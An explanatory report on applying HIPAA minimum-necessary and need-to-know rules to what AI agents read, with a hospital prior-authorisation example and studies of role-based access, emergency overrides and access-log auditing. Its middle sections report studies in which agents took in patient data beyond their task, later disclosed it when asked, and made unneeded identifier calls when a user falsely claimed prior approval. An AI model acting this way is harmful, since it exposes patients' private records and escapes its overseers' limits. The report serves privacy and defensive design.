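# Applying minimum necessary access rules to the context given to AI agents

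## Minimum necessary, need-to-know and an AI agent's context

Minimum necessary and need-to-know rules limit people's access to sensitive information to what their work requires. The minimum necessary rule is part of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and covers protected health information (PHI), which is health information tied to an identifiable person. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes a duty to take reasonable steps to limit the use and disclosure of PHI, and requests for it, to what the purpose requires. Need-to-know governs classified information. Under the presidential order that the Information Security Oversight Office publishes, a person needs both a security clearance and a determination that the person "requires access to specific classified information" to perform a lawful and authorised government function.

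Officials wrote the minimum necessary and need-to-know rules with people in mind, but sensitive records now also reach AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as search, databases and email, and it takes in whatever those tools return. Context scoping means limiting what the agent takes in to what its current task needs.

Authorisation is permission to open a record, while necessity means that the present task requires it. A nurse authorised to open every chart on her floor may need only six on a given evening. An analyst who works on North Korean missiles does not need the file on an informant in Belgrade, even if her clearance allows her to read it.

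Computers can easily enforce authorisation because it links a person to a record and changes slowly, so a hospital can store it as a list. Necessity changes with every task, so institutions tend to approximate it. For example, HHS lets a hospital adopt a policy under which doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment may open the entire record "as needed", which leaves them to judge the need themselves, without a review of each use.

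It is harder to leave that judgement to an agent, because it has no professional licence to lose. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of agent privacy, observe that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) propose a strict test for medical agents, under which an agent should call a tool that returns patient identifiers only when the task needs them, even if the call is authorised. They add that HIPAA does not require this test for each call. A hospital could choose to impose it on its own software. *SkillScope* (2026), a system for policing the add-on instruction packages that some agents use, checks that every action is both authorised and needed for the user's current task.

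### How information reaches an agent

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop starts with a set of instructions and a request. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a request to an outside program with the arguments it needs, such as a patient number and date range. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the whole text again, including the new result, and produces its next step. A long task can take dozens of these rounds.

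The context is all the text the model receives at one of these steps: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, retrieved records, earlier tool results and any notes from memory. The model retains nothing of a patient's record between steps except what is in the context. The context is therefore a natural place to limit access, because a document that never enters it cannot be quoted from it later.

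Retrieval means fetching records or passages from a store into the context. A developer can have software select the passages before the model starts work. Anthropic describes a move towards "just in time" retrieval, in which the agent starts with light references, such as file paths or stored queries, and loads material as it works. This is a large change for access rules because the model, rather than the developer, chooses what to read.

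An agent can also retain information after the step that required it. Agents on long tasks write notes to a memory store outside the context and read them back later. When a context nears the model's size limit, the model may summarise it and continue from the summary. A diagnosis needed at the fifth step can still be in that summary at the fiftieth.

Developers also have a technical reason to keep contexts small, since models recall particular items less accurately as the text grows. Anthropic advises finding the smallest set of informative text that will do the job. Shortening the context only partly serves privacy, however. Removing an insurance manual could cut thousands of words without protecting anyone, and still leave in a positive HIV test that takes up one line.

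### A hospital agent and a back scan

A hospital might use an agent to request an insurer's approval for a back scan. US insurers often require such approval, known as prior authorisation, before they will pay for a scan, a specialty drug or an operation. In *χ-Bench*, a test of agents on simulated health administration, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) describe how the clinic verifies the patient's coverage, gathers the evidence, submits a packet of documents and handles the insurer's responses until it receives an authorisation number or runs out of appeals. *BABA-Bench* (2026) puts this work at about 13 hours of physician and staff time a week, which partly explains the interest in automating it. Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization in the real world*, reports a 1 January deadline for insurers to adopt new technology for these requests.

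*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found that letters drafted by AI were clinically strong but lacked six categories of administrative content, which had to come from data sources outside the model. An agent that completes the whole request therefore needs tools that can access the patient's record, whereas a model that only drafts letters would need little access.

Suppose the patient has had lower-back pain for three months and her doctor has ordered a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the lower spine. The agent's login opens her entire record, so authorisation is not in doubt. The request concerns payment, so the hospital cannot rely on HIPAA's exemption for treatment, and the minimum necessary rule applies.

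The insurer's criteria largely determine what information the task needs. Evolent (2026), a company that reviews such requests for health plans, accepts several grounds for this scan. One is a new neurological deficit, such as muscle weakness, found on examination. Another is back pain that has not improved after at least six weeks of non-surgical treatment within the last six months. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of need that can be used with these criteria: an item is necessary only if the task could not be completed correctly without it. Together, the criteria and the test give the following result for the eight parts of this patient's record.

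| Part of the record | Does the request need it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes, in part | The insurer must be able to match the request to its member |
| Insurance | Yes | The form requires a member number |
| Back complaint | Yes | Symptoms, examination findings and the treatment tried are the core of the case |
| Imaging | Yes, where relevant | The insurer expects earlier relevant scans; a mammogram is not one |
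| Medicines | In part | Painkillers and steroids count as treatment tried, but the same list may include HIV or psychiatric drugs |
| Psychiatric notes | Doubtful | They may hold a medical reason for abandoning treatment, or mention claustrophobia, which can rule out an MRI |
| HIV test | Doubtful | Immune suppression, with supporting signs or results, is a separate ground for the scan |
| Family history | Doubtful | Some known genetic conditions justify spinal imaging, but a relative's diagnosis is not the patient's |

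The doubtful rows are doubtful because any one of several grounds can justify a scan. *Appropriateness of Lumbar Spine Magnetic Resonance Imaging Requests* turned clinical guidelines into explicit rules. Under one of them, a scan is appropriate if the patient has a warning sign (a category that includes immunosuppression), if symptoms have lasted more than six weeks despite at least six weeks of treatment, or if surgery is under consideration. A patient who has completed six weeks of physiotherapy without relief qualifies on that ground, and her HIV test adds nothing. For a patient three weeks into the pain, with a fever, the same test could determine whether the scan is appropriate. So nobody can mark the HIV test as needed or not needed for back-scan requests in general. Someone or something has to check the rest of the patient's record first.

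The agent must also read more than it sends. In the tasks that Chen and colleagues built, an agent must determine whether each required document is sufficient, insufficient or missing. It can't tell from a file name whether a therapy note contains the measurements the insurer requires. HIPAA's rule covers use inside the hospital as well as disclosure outside it, so what the agent reads needs its own limit, which will be wider than the limit on what goes in the letter.

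### Information that the agent reads and never repeats

The hospital could let the agent read everything and rely on it to keep the HIV test out of the letter. If the agent did so, no clerk would see the result and the insurer would not learn of it. Lee and colleagues call this silent access, and they concede that their measure of it does not directly indicate a legal violation or harm to a patient. The argument for preventing it depends on what can happen to the information once it is in the context.

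Information in an agent's context can shape its later steps. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) point out in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* that user requests, tool results, documents and memory all enter one planning channel with equal influence. Suppose the psychiatric notes record that the patient often misses appointments. The agent's letter might then describe her unfinished physiotherapy as poor attendance, and Evolent does not accept unexplained noncompliance as failed treatment. The insurer could refuse the scan because of that description, even if the letter never mentions psychiatry.

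Later questions can also lead an agent to disclose the information. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs one vital sign but also reads the patient's national ID and home address. To test the consequences of such excess, they let each agent finish its task, switched off its tools and network access, and then asked it another question. All ten models disclosed sensitive items in some cases. Some of these disclosures came without any recorded over-acquisition, so the test does not attribute them all to careless reading, but it does show how readily a model will answer from what remains in its context. In the hospital, such a question might come from a billing clerk who asks the agent whether there is "anything else on file" about the patient.

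An agent's context can also be copied. Lahjouji and Colaco list the places where an agent's working material can end up before any answer appears: the query it writes, the rows returned, the arguments it passes to a tool, and the text in its scratchpad. A logging system or an outside service may hold copies of any of these. Memory written in one session can also appear in another, with a different user. Even if the hospital restricted the original psychiatric note to a few staff, nothing guarantees that the restriction applies to the copies.

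The finished letter shows none of this. Lee and colleagues observe that a competent answer to a clinical question may leave out the patient's identifiers whether or not the agent fetched them, so an inspector who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the agent fetched more than it needed.

### Four questions to ask of each system

Anyone designing a system that limits access by need has to work out who decides what the task needs, when the limit applies, who checks, and how people or programs get around it. These questions apply to nurses and analysts as much as to software.

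Hospitals mostly decide in advance what information is needed, through written policies that match classes of staff to categories of information. In government, whoever holds the document decides. A US government briefing hosted by The Black Vault, an online archive, makes the holder responsible for confirming the requester's identity, clearance and need-to-know. One person therefore requests the information and another judges the need, whereas an agent that does its own retrieval does both. A developer can move the judgement elsewhere, for instance to a fixed rule for each type of task, a second model or a member of staff. In the back-scan case, the insurer also contributes to the judgement, because its form defines a complete request and HHS allows the hospital to rely on the insurer's view of the minimum where that is reasonable.

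The timing of a limit determines what it can prevent. The hospital could give the agent no tool that opens psychiatric notes. It could also check each proposed tool call before it runs, using what is known as a pre-execution gate. Later, it could filter data between the store and the context. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) describes a filter between a long-lived agent's memory and the agents it assigns to particular tasks, which passes on only the data each one strictly needs. If the hospital inspects only the finished letter, the agent has already read everything. Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent's permissions should follow the current task and not last for a whole session, a far shorter time than the months or years a nurse keeps a role.

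Checking usually begins with an access log, which records who or what opened which information, and when. A nurse's entry shows that her login opened a chart at 2:10 a.m., but not why. An agent's log can be fuller, since software can record every tool call with its arguments and results, and often the model's written reasoning. Lee and colleagues caution, however, that such reasoning does not establish the actual grounds for a decision. Even with a complete log, the reviewer needs a standard of necessity to compare it with.

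A curious employee can evade an access rule by giving a false reason for opening a chart. With an agent, the pressure to break the rule may come from its user. Lee and colleagues tested five models, and three of them made unneeded calls for patient identifiers most often when the user's message asserted, without evidence, that someone had already approved every tool call. An agent can also overstep a limit when nobody is trying to defeat it. Zhang and colleagues assumed honest users and uncompromised tools and made sure that every task could be completed within its proper scope, but all ten agents still took in data from outside that scope in some cases.

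## Roles, protocols and emergency overrides in hospitals

US hospitals' written access policies follow from two passages of the federal regulations (45 CFR). Section 164.502(b) contains the minimum necessary duty, and section 164.514(d) lists what a hospital must do to comply. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which advises HHS, goes through that list in its *Recommendation on the HIPAA Minimum Necessary Standard* (2016).

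The hospital first identifies the staff members, or classes of staff, who need PHI to do their jobs, the types of information each needs, and any conditions on that access. A billing clerk, for example, might see diagnoses and procedure codes but no therapy notes, and only for patients with an open bill.

A hospital follows a different procedure when it discloses information to outsiders or requests information from them. For recurring cases, such as insurance claims, it can write a standard protocol that specifies what to disclose or request, and nobody has to review each case. For unusual cases, it must write criteria and have someone apply them case by case.

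A hospital also needs a specific justification for using or sharing an entire medical record. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a set of answers to common questions, staff don't have to justify each case if the hospital's policies document that an identified purpose reasonably needs the whole record.

The rule therefore seldom requires a separate decision each time an employee opens a chart. It requires individual review only for unusual disclosures and requests, and inside the hospital the employee's role usually determines access.

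Many hospitals still had no standard protocols for applying the minimum necessary rule by 2016. The American Health Information Management Association surveyed its members for an NCVHS hearing, and 306 acute care hospitals and health systems replied. About half had minimum necessary policies and a process for checking requests against them. Fewer than a third had a working definition of "minimum necessary" or standard protocols for applying it. Some witnesses told NCVHS that protocols could be counterproductive because a hospital would have to maintain scores of them.

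### Exemptions and reliance on the requester

HHS lists six situations in which the minimum necessary rule does not apply:

- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or requests by one
- disclosures to the patient
- uses and disclosures that the patient has authorised
- uses and disclosures that HIPAA's own administrative standards require, such as the mandatory fields in an electronic claim
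- disclosures to HHS for enforcement
- uses and disclosures that other laws require

The treatment exemption probably matters most from day to day. It lets a hospital send the whole chart when it refers a patient to an outside specialist. HHS words the exemption in terms of disclosures and requests, so the minimum necessary rule still applies when a nurse opens a chart on her own ward. If hospital policy gives treating staff the whole record, she has much the same freedom as the exemption would give her.

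Some witnesses at the NCVHS hearing wanted the limit to cover treatment as well. Others warned about the effects on patient care, safety, legal liability and efficiency, and the committee recommended no change. Even supporters of a limit on treatment conceded that it would require software with privacy functions that did not exist in practice. Context scoping is an attempt to build such functions.

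A hospital may also accept a requester's own statement of what is needed, if doing so is reasonable. HHS allows this for public officials, other organisations that HIPAA covers, professionals who work for the hospital or its contractors, and researchers with the right documents from an ethics or privacy board. The hospital can always decide for itself what is needed.

Relying on a requester's word saves hospitals work, but it lets the party that wants the information decide how much is necessary. Privacy advocates and clinicians objected that public health officials could overreach because hospitals would defer to them. In 2009 Congress made the holder of the information responsible for determining the minimum, but HHS kept the provision allowing reliance on public officials when it revised the rules in 2013. The rules' list of requesters whose word a hospital may rely on does not include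 software, so on its face it does not cover an agent's own statement that it needs a record.

HHS amended the wider Privacy Rule in November 2026, almost six years after proposing the changes, to support care coordination and strengthen patients' rights (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). The changes include a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to health apps, and sharing information with social care (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Because care coordination is closely related to treatment, hospitals need to check their minimum necessary policies, and the exemptions listed above, against the amended text.

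HHS last reviewed its minimum necessary guidance in 2013, and the guidance does not mention AI. HHS's 2008 answer about electronic networks, *How may the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard apply*, is more relevant. It allows networks to automate the standard for routine disclosures and requests through protocols, business rules and standardised data, but cautions that complex or unusual ones may need individual review. Software that assembles the same packet for the same insurer fits the routine case, but it is less clear whether an agent that chooses which notes to read does.

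### Why roles end up broad

Most electronic record systems use role-based access control, in which administrators attach permissions to roles and assign employees to those roles. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, traces the model to 1992. The model is attractive because a hospital can manage access for thousands of employees through far fewer roles.

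Lillian Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), describes care processes as often unpredictable and hard to map to strict rules. A patient admitted with a broken hip may turn out to have fallen because of a psychiatric drug. Staff also move between wards, and doctors on call take patients from several departments. Hystad writes that other safety-critical systems, such as railway signalling and banking, normally deny access when there is doubt, while hospitals normally allow it because a denial can harm the patient.

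Roles can be too narrow and too broad at the same time. Hystad cites a 2008 survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 26.5% said missing access had prevented them from doing tasks. In a later survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 51.9% agreed at least slightly that they could open information on patients they were not responsible for. These are self-reports from different groups, but one would expect both problems when a fixed role has to cover changing work.

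Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, tested access to electronic patient records in 16 departments of four large hospital trusts in April and May 2014, and reported its findings in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. Authorised employees carried out the tests while auditors watched and recorded the results. Managers had assigned roles with little assessment of what each person needed. None of the trusts routinely ended an employee's access after an internal move, and some employees held access they did not know about. At one trust, pharmacists and nutritionists who worked in physical medicine had ordinary access to psychiatric records.

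The auditors also found that in departments using DIPS, a widely used Norwegian record system, staff could see every admission, outpatient visit and referral without opening the patient's record. The referrals could include diagnoses. Adjusting roles would not close this gap, because restricting who may open a document does little good if the list of documents shows what is wrong with the patient.

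### The emergency override

A hospital that narrows the access each role has needs a quick way for staff to open a blocked record, usually an emergency override, often called "break the glass". The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, explains in *Are "Break-the-Glass" functions required for employee EHR access?* that the user must authenticate again and enter a specific reason before a protected chart opens. Compliance staff can then follow up on the access. HIPAA does not require hospitals to put this control on all their employees' own medical records, and the AMA argues against doing so because the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients.

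Norwegian hospitals have had two versions of the override, both of which require a reason. The ordinary one opens the record of a patient outside the employee's current list, such as someone already discharged or on another ward. The emergency one can open any patient's record.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system and concluded that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference* (Haigh, Payne and Epstein, 2007) reports that the share presented at the conference was about 25% of accesses, concentrated in certain wards. Hystad cites Rostad's later thesis for a lower figure of 17% of all record openings, or 54,096 ordinary overrides in one month at eight hospitals. In the same month,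 staff used the true emergency override 67 times, about once for every 800 ordinary overrides. The 25% and 17% figures may come from different samples or ways of counting.

*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had used self-authorisation to access about half of 100,000 patient records.

The reasons staff entered were of limited use. Rostad and Edsberg found that the size of the log and the fixed or uninformative reasons in it made searching for misuse infeasible. The informative reasons did show which legitimate needs the ordinary roles had missed. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, according to a project that Hystad cites, overrides accounted for about 15% of opened documents, and a third of the most frequent users did not deliberately choose a reason. Little had improved by the 2014 audit. Employees told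 Riksrevisjonen that the listed reasons did not suit their work, and every system accepted any word or character as a reason. At the University Hospital of North Norway, an ordinary override by one employee also opened the record to other staff for 24 hours without requiring them to give a reason.

Portuguese law restricts genetic information to a defined group of professionals, and in May 2009 the São João hospital in Porto put an override on its genetic reports. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, reports 842 accesses by people outside the group in the 18 months before the change, all successful. From May 2009 to December 2012, people outside the group made 5,608 attempts. They went ahead in 55% of cases and gave up in 45% after seeing a warning about the law and the consequences.

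The logs don't show how much of the 45% was snooping prevented and how much was doctors being put off from opening reports they needed. People outside the group also made 91% of all attempts in the later period, which suggests that the hospital had defined the group too narrowly. Among those who wrote their own reason, 52% said that they were treating the patient and had ordered the test. One user gave this explanation 124 times, and another selected "urgency" 134 times. Many of these statements may have been true, but a reviewer would have learned little from reading the same reason so many times.

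Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, studied overrides outside hospitals. Its report, *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, covers 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies, chosen because central logs showed they had used emergency access to the national health record in 2022. In a survey, 65% of respondents said no such access had taken place. When the regulator asked why they used the function, more than 63% chose no reason that matched the law's emergency provision. Many of them had the patient's consent or another permitted ground, however, and only 5% gave no lawful reason at all. The OAIC cautions that poor oversight may have led to under-reporting of misuse.

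These studies cover different countries, periods and types of record, but in all of them people often used the override for ordinary work. The override is also one of the few times a hospital asks employees to explain why they need a particular record. They answered in a hurry, often by choosing a reason from a list, and usually nobody checked the answer. A stated reason is therefore weak evidence that the access was necessary, even if the person giving it was honest.

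### Access that follows a decision about care

Since 2001, Norway's standard for electronic records has called for decision-based access, which is stricter than access based on role. An employee may open a patient's record when they have to carry out a decision about that patient's care.

Hystad reproduces an example from the standard. A surgeon decides that a patient should return for a check one year after an operation. She enters the decision in the record, along with what information the check will require. A year later, another doctor in the department opens the record and selects the planned check as his task. The system logs the access under that task and gives him the information he needs, unless the patient has insisted on being asked first.

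The DIPS software applies the idea through triggers. An admission, a planned appointment or a place on the operating list opens the record to the relevant unit's staff. For other work, such as answering a patient's question or giving a second opinion on another ward, the employee chooses a purpose from a list. This design keeps a nurse out of the records of patients who have no connection to her ward. It controls less precisely what she may read once a record is open, because that still depends largely on which types of document her role covers.

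Sørlandet Hospital introduced the stricter decision-based access in 2012 but ended up granting wider access than it had intended. The software could not match access to everyone's working processes, and staff found the frequent overrides cumbersome. Hystad then asked panels of users and system managers to rank the problems over several rounds. Extensive use of overrides was still necessary for patient safety, and it still produced long logs that nobody followed up systematically. A stricter rule seems to make staff use overrides for access their role used to give them, unless the software can recognise what they are doing. Hystad's thesis covers only one record system, though, so it cannot show that the design is unworkable.

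### A role for the back-scan agent

Suppose the hospital treats its back-scan agent as a new employee in the prior authorisation office. It creates a class called "prior authorisation staff" and lists the information that class needs. The list has to cover every request the office handles, including those for specialty drugs, operations and other scans. For a patient who has completed six weeks of physiotherapy without relief, the list gives the agent access to far more information than her request requires.

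| Part of the record | Why the role includes it | What this request needs |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Many scans and operations depend on earlier images | Earlier images of the spine |
| Medicines | Drug requests depend on what the patient has already tried | Painkillers and steroids |
| Psychiatric notes | Some psychiatric drugs need approval | Usually nothing |
| HIV test | Some HIV drugs need approval | Nothing |
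| Family history | Inherited risk can justify a breast scan | Nothing |

Identity, insurance and the back complaint also belong in the role, so the agent can open all eight parts of the record. A condition based on the Norwegian model, which opens a record only while the patient has a pending request, would keep the agent out of other patients' files but would still let it open all of this patient's record.

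The hospital can more easily limit what the agent sends. Requests for spinal scans recur, so the hospital can write a protocol based on the insurer's form. If the request is sent as one of HIPAA's standard electronic transactions, its required fields are exempt from the minimum necessary rule. The rule's application to attached clinical notes was less settled in 2016, when NCVHS asked HHS to explain how it applied to attachments. Hospitals also wanted to know whether sending an insurer more than it needs is a reportable breach. HHS had said only that such disclosures may qualify as breaches and that hospitals must assess them.

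The hospital could define a narrower role for spinal scans alone that excludes psychiatric notes, HIV results and family history. That would suit the patient whose physiotherapy failed, but it would obstruct the request for the feverish patient three weeks into the pain, who may need the HIV result to qualify. The hospital could then restore HIV results to the role, which would expose them for every patient with back pain, or give the agent an override. The override would do little to limit access if the agent wrote its own reasons. Requiring a clerk to approve each one could cause frequent interruptions. At the Norwegian rate of 17%, an agent that opened 30 documents for a request would stop to ask about five times.

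## Access logs in hospitals: audits, snooping and false purposes

Hospital roles are broad and overrides are routine, so hospitals rely heavily on finding misuse after it happens. Their main evidence is the access log, which HIPAA's Security Rule requires them to keep (Hoang, 2026, *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*).

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) studies the log of CareWeb, the record system at the University of Michigan Health System. The main fields in each entry are the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, such as viewing lab reports. In the paper's example, a patient, Alice, looks up who has opened her record. She finds that a nurse, a doctor and a radiologist opened it on one day in January, and a surgeon opened it in April. The surgeon's entry would look the same whether he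 had operated on Alice or was curious about a neighbour.

The log has no field for the reason for access. A hospital can make staff enter one every time, but this is a heavy burden, and the override reasons in Norway and Porto show that such answers can be of little use. A log entry also identifies a login, which may not belong to the person at the screen. If a nurse leaves a ward computer logged in and a colleague uses it, or if two people share a password, the log shows the wrong employee.

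### Complaints and *I v. Finland*

Hospitals often review their access logs only when a patient complains. This works only if the patient suspects improper access and the log can show whether it happened. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a case decided by the European Court of Human Rights, the log could not settle the patient's suspicion.

The applicant in *I v. Finland* worked as a nurse from 1989 to 1994 at a public hospital that was also treating her for HIV. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's summary of the case, all hospital staff could open the patient register, which included diagnoses. In 1992 she began to suspect that colleagues had learned of her condition by reading her record. She later sought compensation in the Finnish courts but could not prove that the hospital's weak access rules had caused the information to spread.

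The European Court considered it unfair to make her prove this. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Right to Privacy Requires Strict Controls, Safeguards and Protection of Health Information* quotes the Court's reasoning that she would have been "in a less disadvantaged position" before the Finnish courts if the hospital had restricted the file to the staff treating her or logged everyone who opened it. Only the hospital could have kept the evidence she needed, so leaving the burden of proof with her would have let the hospital benefit from its own poor records.

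The court also required "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access, as Pinsent Masons' *Data blunders can breach human rights, rules ECHR* reports, and held that Finland had failed to ensure respect for the nurse's private life. A legal right to claim compensation afterwards was not enough. A complete log would have helped her prove her case, but it would not have kept her colleagues out of the file. Finland had to pay her about €14,000 in damages and €20,000 in costs, according to Digital Health's *European Court fines Finland for data breach*.

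Patients would be better able to complain if they could see the log. In 2011 HHS proposed giving them reports that named everyone who had opened their electronic records. Fabbri and LeFevre expected these lists to be long and full of names that patients wouldn't recognize. A patient probably knows her family doctor's name, but not the names of the intake nurse or the radiologist who read her X-ray. She might report several people who had opened her record for their work and miss the person who was snooping.

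### Lists of well-known patients

Hospitals also monitor access to the records of well-known patients. Fabbri and LeFevre cite the hospital employees who opened Britney Spears's medical record in 2008. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the hospital would punish the snooping. The same year, the US State Department fired two people for viewing Barack Obama's passport file.

A list of this kind takes little work to monitor. It contains so few patients that a compliance officer can examine each access by hand and ask the employee about it. However, a hospital can't list everyone an employee might be curious about. A former husband, a sister-in-law or a new neighbour is of interest only to that employee, and the compliance office doesn't know of the connection.

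The office also cannot read the whole log. In one week, CareWeb recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients.

### Searching the database for a reason

Fabbri and LeFevre started from the idea that a legitimate access usually leaves traces elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointments table contains a row with both names, and that row explains why he opened her record. They wrote such reasons as general database queries called explanation templates. A template must trace a path from the patient in the log entry, through other tables, to the user in the same entry.

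The path can have several steps. Suppose Bob had an appointment with Dr Mike, and Dr Dave opened Bob's record. If the staff table lists both doctors under paediatrics, the path runs from Bob to Mike to the department to Dave. "Bob had an appointment with someone" does not qualify, because it doesn't connect Bob to Dave in particular. A repeat access, where the same user has opened the same record before, does qualify.

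The study covered one week of the CareWeb log, with names removed. The first version used about 51,000 appointments, 3,000 visits and 76,000 documents, such as doctors' notes. These records did not explain many accesses by radiologists, pathologists and pharmacists, because they rarely have appointments with patients, so the researchers added lab, medication and radiology orders.

Nurses posed a similar problem, since an appointment names the doctor and no record links her to the nurses she works with. Official departments were a poor guide to who worked with whom. "Pediatrics" and "Nursing-Pediatrics" had separate codes although their staff worked together, and medical students shared one code while working all over the hospital.

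Fabbri and LeFevre instead inferred working groups from the log. Two users get a stronger link if they open the same records, and each shared record counts for more if few other people opened it. A record opened by *n* users adds 1/*n*² to the link between any two of them. In a small example, two users share one record that three people opened and another that only they opened, so their link is 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36. Two users who share only the first record have a link of about 0.11. A clustering algorithm then divides the network of users into groups with strong internal links.

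The algorithm found 33 groups at the top level, including one that clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included the medical students working there that week. A hospital would have to update the groups regularly, because students and junior doctors can change departments as often as weekly.

With the groups added, the method explained over 94% of all accesses on the seventh day. The figure is that high largely because the method counted every repeat access, in which a user reopened a patient's record, as explained. The week's log had 4.5 million entries but only about 500,000 different pairs of user and patient, so about 89% of the entries were repeats. First accesses were much harder to explain.

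| Accesses examined | What counted as an explanation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All, whole week | A repeat access, or a direct link through an appointment, visit or document | 90% |
| All, day seven | The same, plus links through working groups | Over 94% |
| First accesses, whole week | A direct link through an appointment, visit or document | About 11% |
| First accesses, day seven | A direct link, with lab, medication and radiology orders added | About 34% |
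| First accesses, day seven | A longer link, typically through two kinds of event | 51% |
| First accesses, day seven | A link through working groups | 73% |

Some of the failures came from missing data. The study had appointment data only for the weeks around the log, and about a quarter of first accesses concerned patients with no recorded event. The group templates explained 89% of accesses to patients with a recorded event. Some accesses counted as "first" were repeats, because the user had opened the record before the week began.

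### How many accesses remain to review

If a hospital logs a million accesses a week and can explain 94% of them, 60,000 remain unexplained. Checking them at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or 125 people working 40 hours a week. At the same rate, 270,000 of Michigan's 4.5 million accesses would be unexplained.

A hospital could reduce the work by reviewing each pair of user and patient once, however often the user opened the record. Few compliance offices could review the remaining pairs every week, though. Of Michigan's 500,000 pairs, about 135,000 would be left if the templates explained 73% of them, or 55,000 if they explained 89%, the rate they achieved where data existed.

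Most of those accesses were probably legitimate. The most unexplained accesses came from the nurses who help with intravenous lines, anaesthesiology, health information management, and paging and information services. Intravenous-line nurses visit patients across the hospital, often with no record of who called them. A reviewer working through the list would spend much of the week asking such nurses to explain ordinary work.

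The researchers suggest a less demanding use of the method. A patient who looks at her log could see an explanation beside each name, such as "had an appointment with Dr Dave", and report only the accesses that still look odd. Thousands of patients would then share the review, and they know things the hospital doesn't, such as which employee is a cousin. The nurse in Finland, for example, might have recognised a name at once.

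### Snooping that looks legitimate

The accesses that the method explains may also include snooping. To measure how often it would accept an improper access, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake entries, each pairing a random user with a random patient. With working groups at the level they preferred, over 90% of the explained first accesses were real. When they added the lab, medication and radiology orders, the figure at that level fell to 66%, so about a third of the explained accesses were fake.

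Random fake accesses are an easy test because each user opens the records of very few patients, so a random pair of user and patient has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of matching a pair in the real log. Snoopers look up people they know rather than random patients, and hospital employees know many other hospital employees. If a nurse becomes a patient at her own hospital and a curious colleague who works with her doctor opens her record, the colleague's place in the doctor's working group would seem to explain the access.

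A more basic weakness is that an earlier access counts as an explanation for a later one. Someone who opens an ex-wife's record without cause on Monday will have a recorded explanation for opening it again on Tuesday. A hospital could fix this by requiring the first access in each series to have some other explanation, but the share of accesses explained would then fall well below 94%.

Even a correct explanation covers only the connection between an employee and a patient. In the back-scan case, the doctor's order would explain why a clerk in the prior authorisation office opened the patient's record, but not whether the clerk needed to see the HIV test. The log's action code might show that the clerk viewed lab results. However, the templates do not compare what someone viewed with what the task required, so explanation-based auditing cannot show that the access met the minimum necessary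 rule.

### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection uses patterns in users' behaviour to find unusual accesses. Fabbri and LeFevre describe a system by Chen and Malin that compares each user's pattern with those of others who open similar records. It assesses the user's behaviour as a whole, so it is suited to detecting habitual misuse. If an employee opened one celebrity's chart after years of proper use, their pattern would barely change.

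Hoang reviews later methods, including one from 2014 that compares employees with their peers, much as a shopping site compares customers. EHR-BERT (2024) uses a language-model architecture to find abnormalities in sequences of clinical events. It produced fewer false alarms than older methods, but Hoang warns that compliance staff have trouble explaining why such a model raised an alert. That is a serious drawback when the next step is to question an employee about misconduct.

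Most earlier studies had used data from one institution, but Hoang studied records shared among several hospitals and clinics. Hoang simulated a network of eight providers and gave each log entry more context than usual, including the hour, the session length, the number of days since the patient's discharge, and whether the user's organisation matched the one that held the record. The data set had 500 sessions, 99 of them deliberately abnormal.

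Simple written rules caught all 99 abnormal sessions, and about 85% of their alerts were correct. An Isolation Forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and flags whatever it can separate in a few splits, raised fewer alerts but missed some of the sessions. The strongest combined signal was a user from a different provider opening a record outside normal hours. Hoang recommends that providers first agree on common log fields, then run the rules for coverage and use the Isolation Forest to decide which alerts to review first.

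The perfect score is weak evidence of how the rules would do in a working hospital, because the same study created both the abnormal sessions and the rules for finding them. The proportion of abnormal sessions, which was one in five in the simulation, matters even more. A precision of 0.85 with 99 correct alerts implies about 17 false ones among the 401 normal sessions, or roughly 4%. At that rate, a million normal sessions would produce about 44,000 false alerts. If there were also 100 cases of real snooping and the rules caught them all, about one alert in 440 would be genuine.

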